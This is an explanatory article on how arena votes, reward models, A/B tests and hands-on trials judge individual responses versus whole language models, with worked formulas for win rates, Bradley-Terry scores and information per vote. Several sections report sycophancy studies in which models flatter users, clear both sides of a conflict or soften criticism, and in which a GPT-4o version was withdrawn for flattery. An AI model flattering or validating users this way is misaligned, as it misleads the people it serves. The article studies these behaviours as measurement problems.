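# Judging whole models versus judging individual outputs as alignment feedback

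## What is judged: a response, a conversation or a model

Alignment is the work of making a large language model behave as people want. Many of the qualities people want, such as tact or good sense about when to refuse, can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers rely on human judgement to shape and compare their models. These judgements come in two kinds. Response-level feedback is a judgement about particular outputs, such as which of two answers to a question is better. Model-level feedback is a judgement or score about a whole model, such as its rank on a leaderboard, the result of a product trial, or the verdict of a tester who has worked with it for a week. Developers mostly use response-level feedback to train models and model-level feedback to rank them, select them and decide which to release. People easily confuse the two because the best-known scores for whole models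 are calculated from millions of votes on individual answers.

### Responses, policies and those who compare them

A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model returns. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a poor one the next. Researchers therefore treat a model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and treat each response as one sample from that policy.

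Response-level feedback is usually a pairwise preference, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters could instead give marks out of ten, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they avoided this because it is hard to hold a large crowd of raters to one marking scheme, and comparisons don't need one.

Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, is a public website that collects such comparisons from any visitor. The research organisation LMSYS opened it in 2023, and a company named Arena now runs it. In each battle, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast blind count toward the rankings. A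 visitor who cannot decide may keep talking to both models before voting, in which case the vote compares two short conversations. Most battles in the early data were brief, though, with an average of 1.3 turns. Other groups have adapted the format. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, which runs battles inside programmers' editors, and SciArena, which covers questions about the scientific literature. In DSArena itself, people compare finished data-analysis reports, so a "response" may be a slide deck.

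Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use two kinds of program in their place. They train a reward model on response-level feedback to score new responses, then use its scores to train another model. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to compare or score outputs. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, distinguish judges that score one item at a time, judges that compare two, and judges that rank a whole list. They warn that these methods can give conflicting results. For example, a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them together. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, note that changing the judge on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and moved the model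 from second place to eighth.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users one version of a product and other users another, then compares outcomes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Expert testers at the company also spend long stretches with each new model to get a feel for its behaviour, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

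### What the rater looks at, and what the result is about

Any of these judgements raises the separate questions of what the rater examines and what people later attribute the result to.

| Judgement | What the rater looks at | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison for training | Two responses to one prompt | Those two responses |
| Arena battle | Two responses, or two short conversations | Two models |
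| LLM judge on a benchmark | Usually two responses to a set prompt | A model's win rate |
| A/B test | Whatever one version does during the trial | Two versions of a product |
| Hands-on test | Hours or days of work with one model | That model |

The arena battle is unusual because the user compares two responses but votes for a model. Chiang and colleagues write that the user "casts a vote for the model that delivers the preferred response". The voter had a question and preferred one of two answers, and may not have thought about the models at all.

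An A/B test judges the model in a stronger sense. Each user has one version for a while, with no need to compare it with another, and the combined effect of many responses can show up in whether they come back, complain or give up. Arena now also runs something similar for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. Its Agent Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares how the sessions went, for instance whether the user marked the task as a success, without any pairwise vote. The data in such a trial can still be about single responses, since a thumbs-up is a reaction to one answer, but the random assignment of whole models lets the experimenter attribute the difference to the model. The comparison covers only the outcomes someone chose to record. A tester's verdict after days of use isn't limited to a fixed list of outcomes, but it rests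 on the taste of a few people.

### The formula that joins the levels

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write the link between responses and models in one line. For two policies A and B,

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim A(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim B(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, P(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\big]$$

In the formula, P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ when the prompt is x. The formula averages this probability over the responses that A and B might give to x, weighting each response by how often its model would give it. It then averages over prompts, where ρ stands for how often each prompt turns up. The result is A's win rate against B, and A counts as the preferred model if this rate is at least one half.

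Suppose that 70% of prompts are everyday questions and 30% are about code, and that people prefer model A's response to model B's 60% of the time on everyday questions but only 30% of the time on code. A's win rate is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, which makes A slightly the better model. If code made up half of the prompts, A's win rate would fall to 0.45 without any change in either model's responses, and B would be the better model.

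A single vote samples this average with one prompt, one response from each model and one person. If prompts, responses and people are sampled in the right proportions, the mean of many votes approaches the win rate, which is what justifies turning judgements of responses into scores for models. A rater who is often wrong about single responses can still help rank models, because mistakes that vary at random from battle to battle tend to cancel. An accurate ranking is therefore not evidence that each vote behind it is reliable. Kargi and Salinas tested eight LLM judges against human arena votes and found weak agreement on single battles, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.15 and 0.23. Yet the same judges' rankings of 55 models correlated with the human leaderboard at 0.87 to 0.98. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) shows a smaller gap for long research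 reports, where automatic scores correlated with experts' preferences at 0.40 across systems and 0.25 across individual reports.

The formula holds for a fixed mix of prompts and raters, but in practice the mix changes. Since March 2026 Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and on 12 May it began to count those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that they shift the prompts toward longer queries, harder problems, coding and instruction following, which changes ρ in the formula. The company also found that these voters favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same organisation as the model earlier in the chat, and it added corrections for both.

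Raters change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes by the same person. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People became harder to please but didn't change their minds about which answer was better. The averaging formula is therefore fairly safe, since it needs only the choice between two answers, but approval rates are harder to compare across a year.

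A deeper assumption is that value lies in single responses. Suppose that when asked to "tell me a joke", model A always tells the same joke, while model B picks from a hundred others that are each exactly as funny. The formula gives a win rate of one half, but anyone who asks twice will prefer model B. The formula misses repetition because no single pair of responses contains it. For the same reason, it misses advice that contradicts what the model said days earlier and the slow effect of daily flattery. Letting y stand for a whole conversation helps, but still leaves out effects that span several conversations. An A/B test or a week of hands-on use can at least detect some of these.

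### The arena scale

The averaging formula yields one number for every pair of models. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, which makes 90,951 pairs, and many of those models presumably never met. Arenas therefore summarise the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength, θ, and predicts the odds of winning from the difference between strengths:

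$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Strengths on this scale are small numbers close to zero. To make them look like chess ratings, the usual practice is to report the score S = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ. In terms of these arena scores the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

The 1500 is arbitrary, since only differences enter. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to one, so the stronger model should win about 64% of battles. On the November leaderboard the top model, a version of Gemini 4, stood at 1,527 and the runner-up at 1,520. Seven points predict a win rate of 51%. The fifteenth model, at 1,493, should still win about 45% of its battles against the first, and even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model at 1,305, should win more than one in five. (Arena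 adjusts its scores for features such as length, so raw counts of wins can differ somewhat.)

Many people still call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess system that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) adopted when the site opened. Elo ratings change after every game because chess players get better or worse. A fixed version of a model doesn't change, so in December 2023 the site switched to Bradley-Terry, which treats strength as constant and ignores the order of the games. The switch exposed a problem when Arena separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, which it had pooled. The March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the March version. Users may really have preferred the older version, but it was no longer on the site by July, and the operators could not rule out that the visitors or their prompts had changed since then. They brought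 it back to collect direct comparisons.

### One vote along two routes

Suppose a visitor asks two models, L and R, how to get red wine out of a wool rug. L's response, shown on the left, gives four lines on cold water and vinegar. R's response, shown on the right, is a page long. The visitor presses "left is better".

As training data, this vote becomes a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The names L and R play no part. A reward model r takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and training adjusts it so as to increase

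$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If r currently gives the short answer 0.2 and the long one 0.7, it predicts this vote with a probability of only 38%, so training pushes the first score up and the second down. A developer can then put the reward model to work on another model. In the procedure OpenAI describes, the company has a model write responses to a prompt, rates them by its reward signals, and updates the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The vote about the rug may in this way alter how some third model, absent from the battle, writes about stains or about anything else that r scores in a similar way.

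The leaderboard is calculated without the text of the responses. The minimal example in the ranking code published by LMArena (the company's name until January 2026) loads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how each battle then becomes a row with one entry per model, +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the rest, together with an outcome of 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. A logistic regression on all the rows finds the strengths that best predict the outcomes. If L stood at 1,450 and R at 1,550, the formula gave L a 36% chance of winning, and the vote for L raises its score very slightly and lowers R's. This also raises L's predicted chances on sonnets, tax questions and Python, though the visitor had none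 of these in mind.

Reward models and leaderboards use the same equation, with r(x, y) in the first and θ in the second. A reward model generalises from this response to other texts, whichever model wrote them, while a leaderboard generalises to everything else that L might write.

Neither equation can naturally represent the fourth button, "both are bad", which made up about a sixth of the votes in Chen and colleagues' data. If the visitor had pressed it, there would have been no preferred response to train on. On the leaderboard, subtracting the same amount from both models' strengths would leave their difference, and so the predicted result, unchanged.

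The same vote can be used to judge a whole model and to judge an individual output. Arena uses votes for its own rankings, releases some of them as public datasets, and shares de-identified conversations with companies that are working to improve their models. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena (2026) dates its "3M+" milestone to April 2025. In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total at more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by the end of June 2026, with over 10 million visitors a month. Each ranking uses only some of these votes. The text leaderboard of November 2026, for example, was based on 9,241,799. The rest presumably belong to the arenas for images, video and code, or to modes whose votes do not count.

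## How much each judgement reveals, and about what

The visitor who preferred the short answer about the wool rug gave evidence about two answers and much weaker evidence about two models. Information theory measures both amounts in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and the information in a vote is the uncertainty it removes on average.

### Bits per vote

Suppose that before anyone votes the two responses are equally likely to be the better one, so the uncertainty is exactly one bit. Suppose also that the voter picks the better response 75% of the time. After the vote, the chosen response has a 75% chance of being the better one, and the remaining uncertainty is

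$$H(0.75) = -0.75 \log_2 0.75 - 0.25 \log_2 0.25 \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

The vote has removed 1 − 0.811, or about 0.19 bits, of uncertainty. The same vote is much weaker evidence about which model is better. If the odds again start equal and the better model wins 55% of battles, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.55) ≈ 0.993 bits, so the vote has removed only about 0.007 bits, roughly 26 times less. Near an even split, the information in bits is close to 2.9 × (p − ½)², where p is the chance that the vote points the right way. The vote beats guessing by 25 percentage points in the first case and by 5 in the second, and squaring that fivefold difference gives a ratio of 25, close to the exact figure.

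The two percentages are compatible. If voters pick the better response in 75% of pairs, a 55% win rate means that the better model wrote the better response in 60% of battles, because 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. If voters never made mistakes, the win rate would rise to 60% and the information about the models to just 0.03 bits. More careful voting can therefore add only a little information about the models, because the weaker model still writes the better response in 40% of battles.

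On the November leaderboard, the first model's predicted win rate against the fifteenth is about 55%. A vote in a battle between the first and second models carries only about 0.0003 bits of information.

The calculation assumes that one response really is better, that voters err equally often in both directions, that the accuracy and the win rate are known in advance, and that nothing is known at the start about which response or model is better. Hardly anyone doubts that the top model beats a small one near the bottom, so a battle between them removes almost no uncertainty about which is better. The 0.007 bits may be no less useful than the 0.19 bits. The 0.19 bits concern a pair of texts that may never come up again, whereas every further battle between the two models adds information about the same question, so rankings become accurate with enough votes.

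A vote on responses can also reveal something about what people want in general. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) measures the information in a comparison by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about a person's reward function, a rule that scores every possible behaviour by how much the person values it. The method selects the question with the largest expected reduction. On this measure, a choice between a short and a long answer about rugs is informative if it reduces uncertainty about many other cases where length matters.

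The 75% is itself an average over easy and hard comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a vote as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value the voter would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the voter gives to it, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand answer. When attention is low, the information about Δ shrinks with the square of β, so half the attention yields a quarter of the information. A 50–50 split can then have two quite different causes. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that nobody notices. In the extreme case where β is zero, a million votes reveal nothing about which answer is better. For alignment the second case is the worrying one, because a fluent and subtly misleading answer is exactly the kind that gets through.

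### What unlimited votes could settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each kind of feedback as a function that turns a reward function into data. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that data, even infinitely many votes, can show which is right.

The problem arises even in a world with just two equally common prompts. Model A gives frank criticism and brief explanations, while model B gives praise and long explanations. Under one reward function, people care most about candour and mildly prefer thoroughness, while under a rival one they care most about brevity and mildly prefer praise.

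| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead, candour account | A's lead, brevity account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is my business plan sound?" | Frank criticism | Praise | +2 | −1 |
| "How do vaccines work?" | Two sentences | A full page | −1 | +2 |
| Average | | | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Both accounts give A the same average lead and the same win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2 becomes 88% of votes and a lead of −1 becomes 27%, for an average of 57%. Anyone who counts only which model won could therefore never learn which account is true, however many votes they collected. But the accounts differ on both prompts, and a developer who trained a new model on the candour account would aim for something frank and thorough, while one who used the brevity account would aim for something flattering and brief. A few dozen votes on the business plan, counted separately, would probably show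 which account is true, since the candour account predicts 88% for the criticism and the brevity account 27%.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a body of data is at least as ambiguous as the data. For example, if we know the models' response probabilities and the mix of prompts, we can compute a win rate from people's preferences between responses, but we can't recover those preferences from the win rate.

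This doesn't quite make model-level comparisons redundant. Skalse and colleagues find that response comparisons reveal how much better one behaviour is only because people make mistakes, and make more of them when the two behaviours are close in value. If people never made mistakes, their votes would reveal only the order of their preferences. In the example, one would learn that people prefer criticism to praise and the full page to the two sentences, but not whether A or B has the higher average value, because that depends on how strong the two preferences are. A trustworthy verdict on the two models would then add information. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when neither of two sources can be computed from the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

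Comparing whole distributions of behaviour can, in principle, also reveal a lot. Skalse and colleagues show that if people could compare every possible distribution, the results would determine the reward function almost as precisely as noisy comparisons of single behaviours do, with only its scale lost in addition. Even one more model, both frank and thorough, would break the tie above. It would differ from A only on vaccines, so people should prefer it to A if the candour account is right and prefer A if the brevity account is right. But in practice there are only a few hundred models, they differ in thousands of ways at once, and nobody builds one to isolate each question. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a complete ranking of policies would reveal, which is the case closest to an ideal leaderboard.

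Response comparisons also miss some information. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the scores of both answers to a question about vaccines wouldn't change any votes. This is harmless if the aim is to choose the best answer to each prompt. Inattention is a bigger problem. Xing proves that for any set of vote shares and any proposed values, some pattern of defaults would make the values consistent with the votes, so votes alone aren't enough to distinguish what people value from what they notice or choose by habit.

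Even if we ignore defaults, uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. A wins 55% of votes against B and the same share against C, while B has an obvious advantage over C and wins 73%. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of votes on each pair puts B first, because B has won the most votes in total.

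Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena battles with a winner, covering 32 models. If one number per model were enough to explain the votes, the log-odds of winning would sum to zero around any loop of models. In the data, 4.2% of the pattern broke this rule, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest on coding prompts, which are hard to judge at a glance. This fits the theory but can't confirm it, because pooling different prompts and voters also produces loops that break the rule.

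### What shows only across many outputs

Some faults lie in a pattern of responses rather than in any single one, and sycophancy is the clearest example. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, and it led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had found the poster at fault, eight models still cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average. But each of those verdicts might reflect a moral standard that differs from Reddit's and is applied evenly to everyone, rather than sycophancy.

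Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, get around this by telling each conflict twice, once from each side. They put 1,000 such pairs to four models and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault. Through the interface that developers use, the rate was 11% for Gemini 3 Flash, 20% for ChatGPT-5.3, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In every such pair, one of the two verdicts matches the community's, and a rater who saw only that one would have no complaint. The contradiction appears when someone puts the two side by side. (The test can't tell flattery from plain leniency, since a model that never blamed anyone would score 100%.)

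Besides taking opposite sides of a conflict, users may describe the same situation confidently, in distress, or in the hope of being told they were right. *SyPS* (2026) argues that sycophancy partly consists of how a model responds to such cues, so a test with one neutral wording may underestimate the sycophancy users will encounter. To detect this, a tester has to vary the wording while keeping the situation fixed, which ordinary feedback almost never does.

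A single answer also can't show that a model lacks variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from every model to each of 100 real requests with no single right answer, and reported 25 models in detail. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that related meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score near 0. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, many models chose a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

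How alarming these figures are depends on what they are compared with. Jiang and colleagues compare them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answer the same request with different ideas also score above 0.8. Much of the reported sameness therefore comes from the measure, but not all of it, since the original pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often. In their own sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river.

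Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models' and people's answers on standard creativity tests and found far less variety across the models' answers.

The trend over time is less clear. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports falling diversity over three years of releases, again by embedding similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures, from sentence-by-sentence matching to how answers open and close. Between 2024 and 2026, models in five families became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Comparisons between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those the models grew further apart. Embeddings showed the models converging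 by 10%, while sentence matching, which agreed better with human judgements of meaning, showed them diverging by almost as much. There is better evidence that each model is becoming more repetitive than that all models are becoming alike.

An arena score detects neither repetition within a model nor sameness across models. Always picking the river hurts a model's score no more than having only one joke does, and if every model picks the river, that choice gives none of them an advantage over the others.

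Other effects take longer to appear than any head-to-head comparison lasts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. According to MIT Media Lab's *Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing in ChatGPT*, brief use of the voice modes was associated with better wellbeing and prolonged daily use with worse. If that pattern is real, raters could approve of every conversation and still miss the harm, because it depends on the number of conversations.

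Longer studies give less clear results, partly because they observe people's habits instead of assigning them. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months. Rising use of social chatbots predicted rising loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found evidence only for the opposite direction, that people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship with lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. It also finds that people who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to be using a chatbot at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). A product team that measured success by continued use would count those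 people as satisfied.

### What a model score leaves out

A model-level result can reveal that something is wrong without indicating what to fix. For example, Klem and Peters measured four kinds of sycophancy through both the developer interface and the consumer app or website. These are the rates for two of their models, with the developer interface first and the consumer version second.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
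|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's view or conduct | 96.2% → 96.4% | 88.7% → 89.8% |
| Softens criticism | 74.8% → 92.3% | 40.3% → 45.9% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 62.8% → 92.7% | 62.0% → 63.1% |
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 20.4% → 44.6% | 82.3% → 43.0% |
| All four pooled | 63.6% → 81.6% | 68.3% → 60.5% |

In DeepSeek's consumer version, one behaviour fell by almost half, one rose a little and two barely moved, but in the pooled row the model just looks somewhat less sycophantic. An engineer with only the pooled figure for ChatGPT might work on its reassuring tone, which is the only thing that did not change. The table also shows that "the model" is hard to score as one thing, because the consumer product behaves so differently from the version most researchers test.

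The first three rows need some caution because GPT-4o labelled the responses. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, GPT-4o matched them on only 64% to 73% of responses. It was especially prone to label answers as accepting the user's framing. The changes between versions are more reliable than the absolute levels, since the same judge labelled both versions. The fourth row doesn't depend on a judge.

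Response-level feedback links each judgement to a specific prompt and response. A developer can read the losing answers, group them by topic, and discover, for example, that most were about medicines or that most began with a compliment. A single score for the whole model, such as 1,493, can't be broken down this way.

A preference between two responses reveals little about what is wrong with either. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Identifying it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but a choice between two options supplies at most one bit. That choice may not even concern the false claim, since the rater may have disliked the tone. To locate an error, someone has to mark the sentence or write down the reason. Training has the same difficulty, because a signal about a whole answer has to be traced to the words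 responsible.

### Judging a set of responses together

Raters can also judge several responses at once, which falls between judging a single response and judging a whole model. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) uses the example of stories about software engineers. A rater has no reason to prefer a story about a woman to one about a man, so comparing two such stories has no right answer. But the rater may well prefer a group of stories with both women and men to a group in which every engineer is a man.

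The method trains a model on judgements of which of two groups of responses is better. But it scores each group by averaging its members' scores, which does not account for variety, even when two members are identical. Training can still make the model's output more varied by raising the probability of the many different responses that appear in preferred groups.

Sets also help with faults that are visible in single responses. If the only accepted answer to a prompt happens to be long, a model trained on it may learn to write long answers when the rater cared about accuracy. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that using more accepted and rejected answers per prompt reduces this kind of bias, provided the answers are independent samples. This corrects for chance in sampling but would not correct for raters who consistently favour long answers. It also doesn't require anyone to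 judge the set as a whole.

The idea looks workable for small sets chosen with a particular fault in mind. Checking a paired conflict only requires comparing two verdicts. Repetition also shows up quickly. If 80% of a model's answers use the river metaphor, two drawn at random will both use it about 64% of the time. If the model chose evenly among ten metaphors, two answers would match only 10% of the time. But the tester must suspect the fault before choosing the set, because two answers to the same request would never expose a habit of siding with whoever is asking, and answers to the two sides of one quarrel would reveal little about repetition.

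The effort of reading limits how many outputs people can judge together. Qiu and colleagues needed at least 30 usable answers per model to each request, which a program can compare but few people would read with care. If Xing is right about attention, a rater who gives a single verdict on 30 answers may supply less information than one who judges two answers. For larger sets, it makes more sense to have software count the repetitions or contradictions and ask people whether they mind them. Raters can't tell from any set of texts whether a user is lonely after months of use, because the evidence is in the user's life.

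## How votes become a model ranking, and what averaging hides

Visitors to an arena can type whatever they like. Some prompts are submitted hundreds of times, some models appear in far more comparisons than others, and many voters see no difference between the two answers. The operators have to turn these votes into one ranking. Several of the choices they make in doing so can change which model comes first, though most look routine.

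### From battles to published scores

Arena's operators first discard some votes. Since July 2025 they have capped the number of battles they keep for each of the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. They also drop battles in which the visitor tried to get a model to reveal its identity, and votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

The remaining battles go into the logistic regression, which needs a winner for each battle. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual practice is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If A wins 40 battles out of 100, B wins 30 and 30 end in ties, A's win rate is 55%, which puts it 35 arena points ahead of B. Without the ties, A's win rate would be 57% and its lead 50 points. The one-model chats that Arena converts into battles produce no ties,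 because the company leaves out anyone who skips the vote. If ties elsewhere still count as half, adding more of these votes will widen the gaps between models even if no model gets better or worse.

Counting half a win treats a tie as evidence that the models are equally good. Some older statistical models of ties make a similar assumption. In Davidson's, from 1970, the chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}$$

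where π is e^θ for each model and ν sets how common ties are. If equal models tie 30% of the time, the formula predicts that models 400 points apart tie only 20% of the time. Arena voters don't behave like this. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined 106,000 text battles and found that the tie rate hardly depended on the gap between the models' ratings. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 battles, ties were about a third more likely on the easiest prompts and on the most objective ones. When Tang and colleagues stopped updating ratings after ties, their predictions of later battles, ties included, improved by 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system.

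Ameli and colleagues found that Davidson's formula and a similar one predicted the observed ties with an error of more than 10%. Letting the tie rate differ from pair to pair reduced the error by two orders of magnitude, but their model doesn't include the prompt either.

Pairs of models also meet unequally often. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, models with high or uncertain scores appear more, partly so that visitors get good answers. To compensate, the regression gives more weight to battles between pairs that rarely meet. The fit maximises

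$$\sum_i \frac{1}{q_i}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

where y is 1 if the left-hand model won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie, p is its predicted chance of winning, and q is that pair's share of all battles. A pair with 100 battles then counts as much as a pair with 10,000, so each of its votes counts a hundred times as much. The price is more noise, and Arena's intervals widened when it adopted its current weights.

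LMArena states that with reweighting the scores "remain unbiased" however it samples the models. This is true in the limited sense that reweighting removes the effect of matchmaking. The weights still help decide the ranking unless the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes exactly, in which case they affect only precision. With the vote shares from the earlier example of uneven attention, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. With equal votes on every pair, B comes first. If B and C met only a tenth as often as the other pairs, an unweighted fit would put A first. Reweighting would put B back on top, leaving A second even though it beats both of its rivals.

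Arena publishes each score with a confidence interval. Since November 2025 it has also given a rank spread, the best and worst rank a model could have if the intervals are right. Suppose three models have intervals of 1522–1532, 1514–1526 and 1508–1516. The middle model could rank first, because its interval overlaps the top model's, or third, because it also overlaps the bottom model's. The intervals account for random variation in which votes came in, but not for the possibility that one number is the wrong way to summarize a model.

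### Whether one number is enough

One way to test a ranking as a summary of votes is to look for circular results, in which one model usually beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. No ranking can reproduce these. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) took about 245,000 arena battles among 57 models and listed every case in which one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept the three in that order 77% of the time, against 68% for Elo. They also ran a standard test for circular results and judged the inconsistencies statistically insignificant. Xing's test on a smaller dataset found slightly more circular results than chance would produce, so any circular pattern in the pooled votes is probably weak.

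Passing such a test doesn't rule out disagreement among voters or different results across prompts. With only two models, one score per model can fit any win rate perfectly, however much the results vary by voter or prompt. The operators lose that variation when they pool the votes, before anyone fits a curve.

The earlier example of everyday and code questions showed that the prompt mix can decide which model wins. To see how much the mix moves the scores, suppose that neither model changes and that A beats B in 55% of battles on casual prompts and 30% on medical ones.

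| Casual / medical prompts | A's win rate | A's lead in arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 52.5% | +17 |
| 80 / 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 42.5% | −53 |
| 0 / 100 | 30% | −147 |

Seventeen points is half the gap between first and fifteenth place on the November leaderboard. Even with a million battles at each mix, A would clearly lead on one board and tie on the other, and each result would be correct for its mix. A hospital choosing a model needs the results in the bottom row.

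The real mix of prompts is lopsided too. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 arena votes from April to July 2025 into 53 topics. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. More than a thousand were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

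Rankings within a topic usually resembled the overall ranking, but the correlation was above 0.93 for server administration and only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models reached the top five there, though none of the dataset's eight Claude models made the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Some of these jumps must be noise, since many topics have few battles per model, but MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics was too far above its record elsewhere to be explained by chance.

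### Disagreement between groups of voters

The same arithmetic applies to people. If 80% of voters slightly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B, the pooled win rate again depends on the mix of voters.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (May 2026) that this happens on a large scale. They used 89,193 arena votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking and 388 separate ones for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. About 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out against opposite votes on the same two models. The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of votes. Scores fitted within a language spread out about a hundred times as widely as the global scores, which they take as a sign that speakers of one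 language agree with each other.

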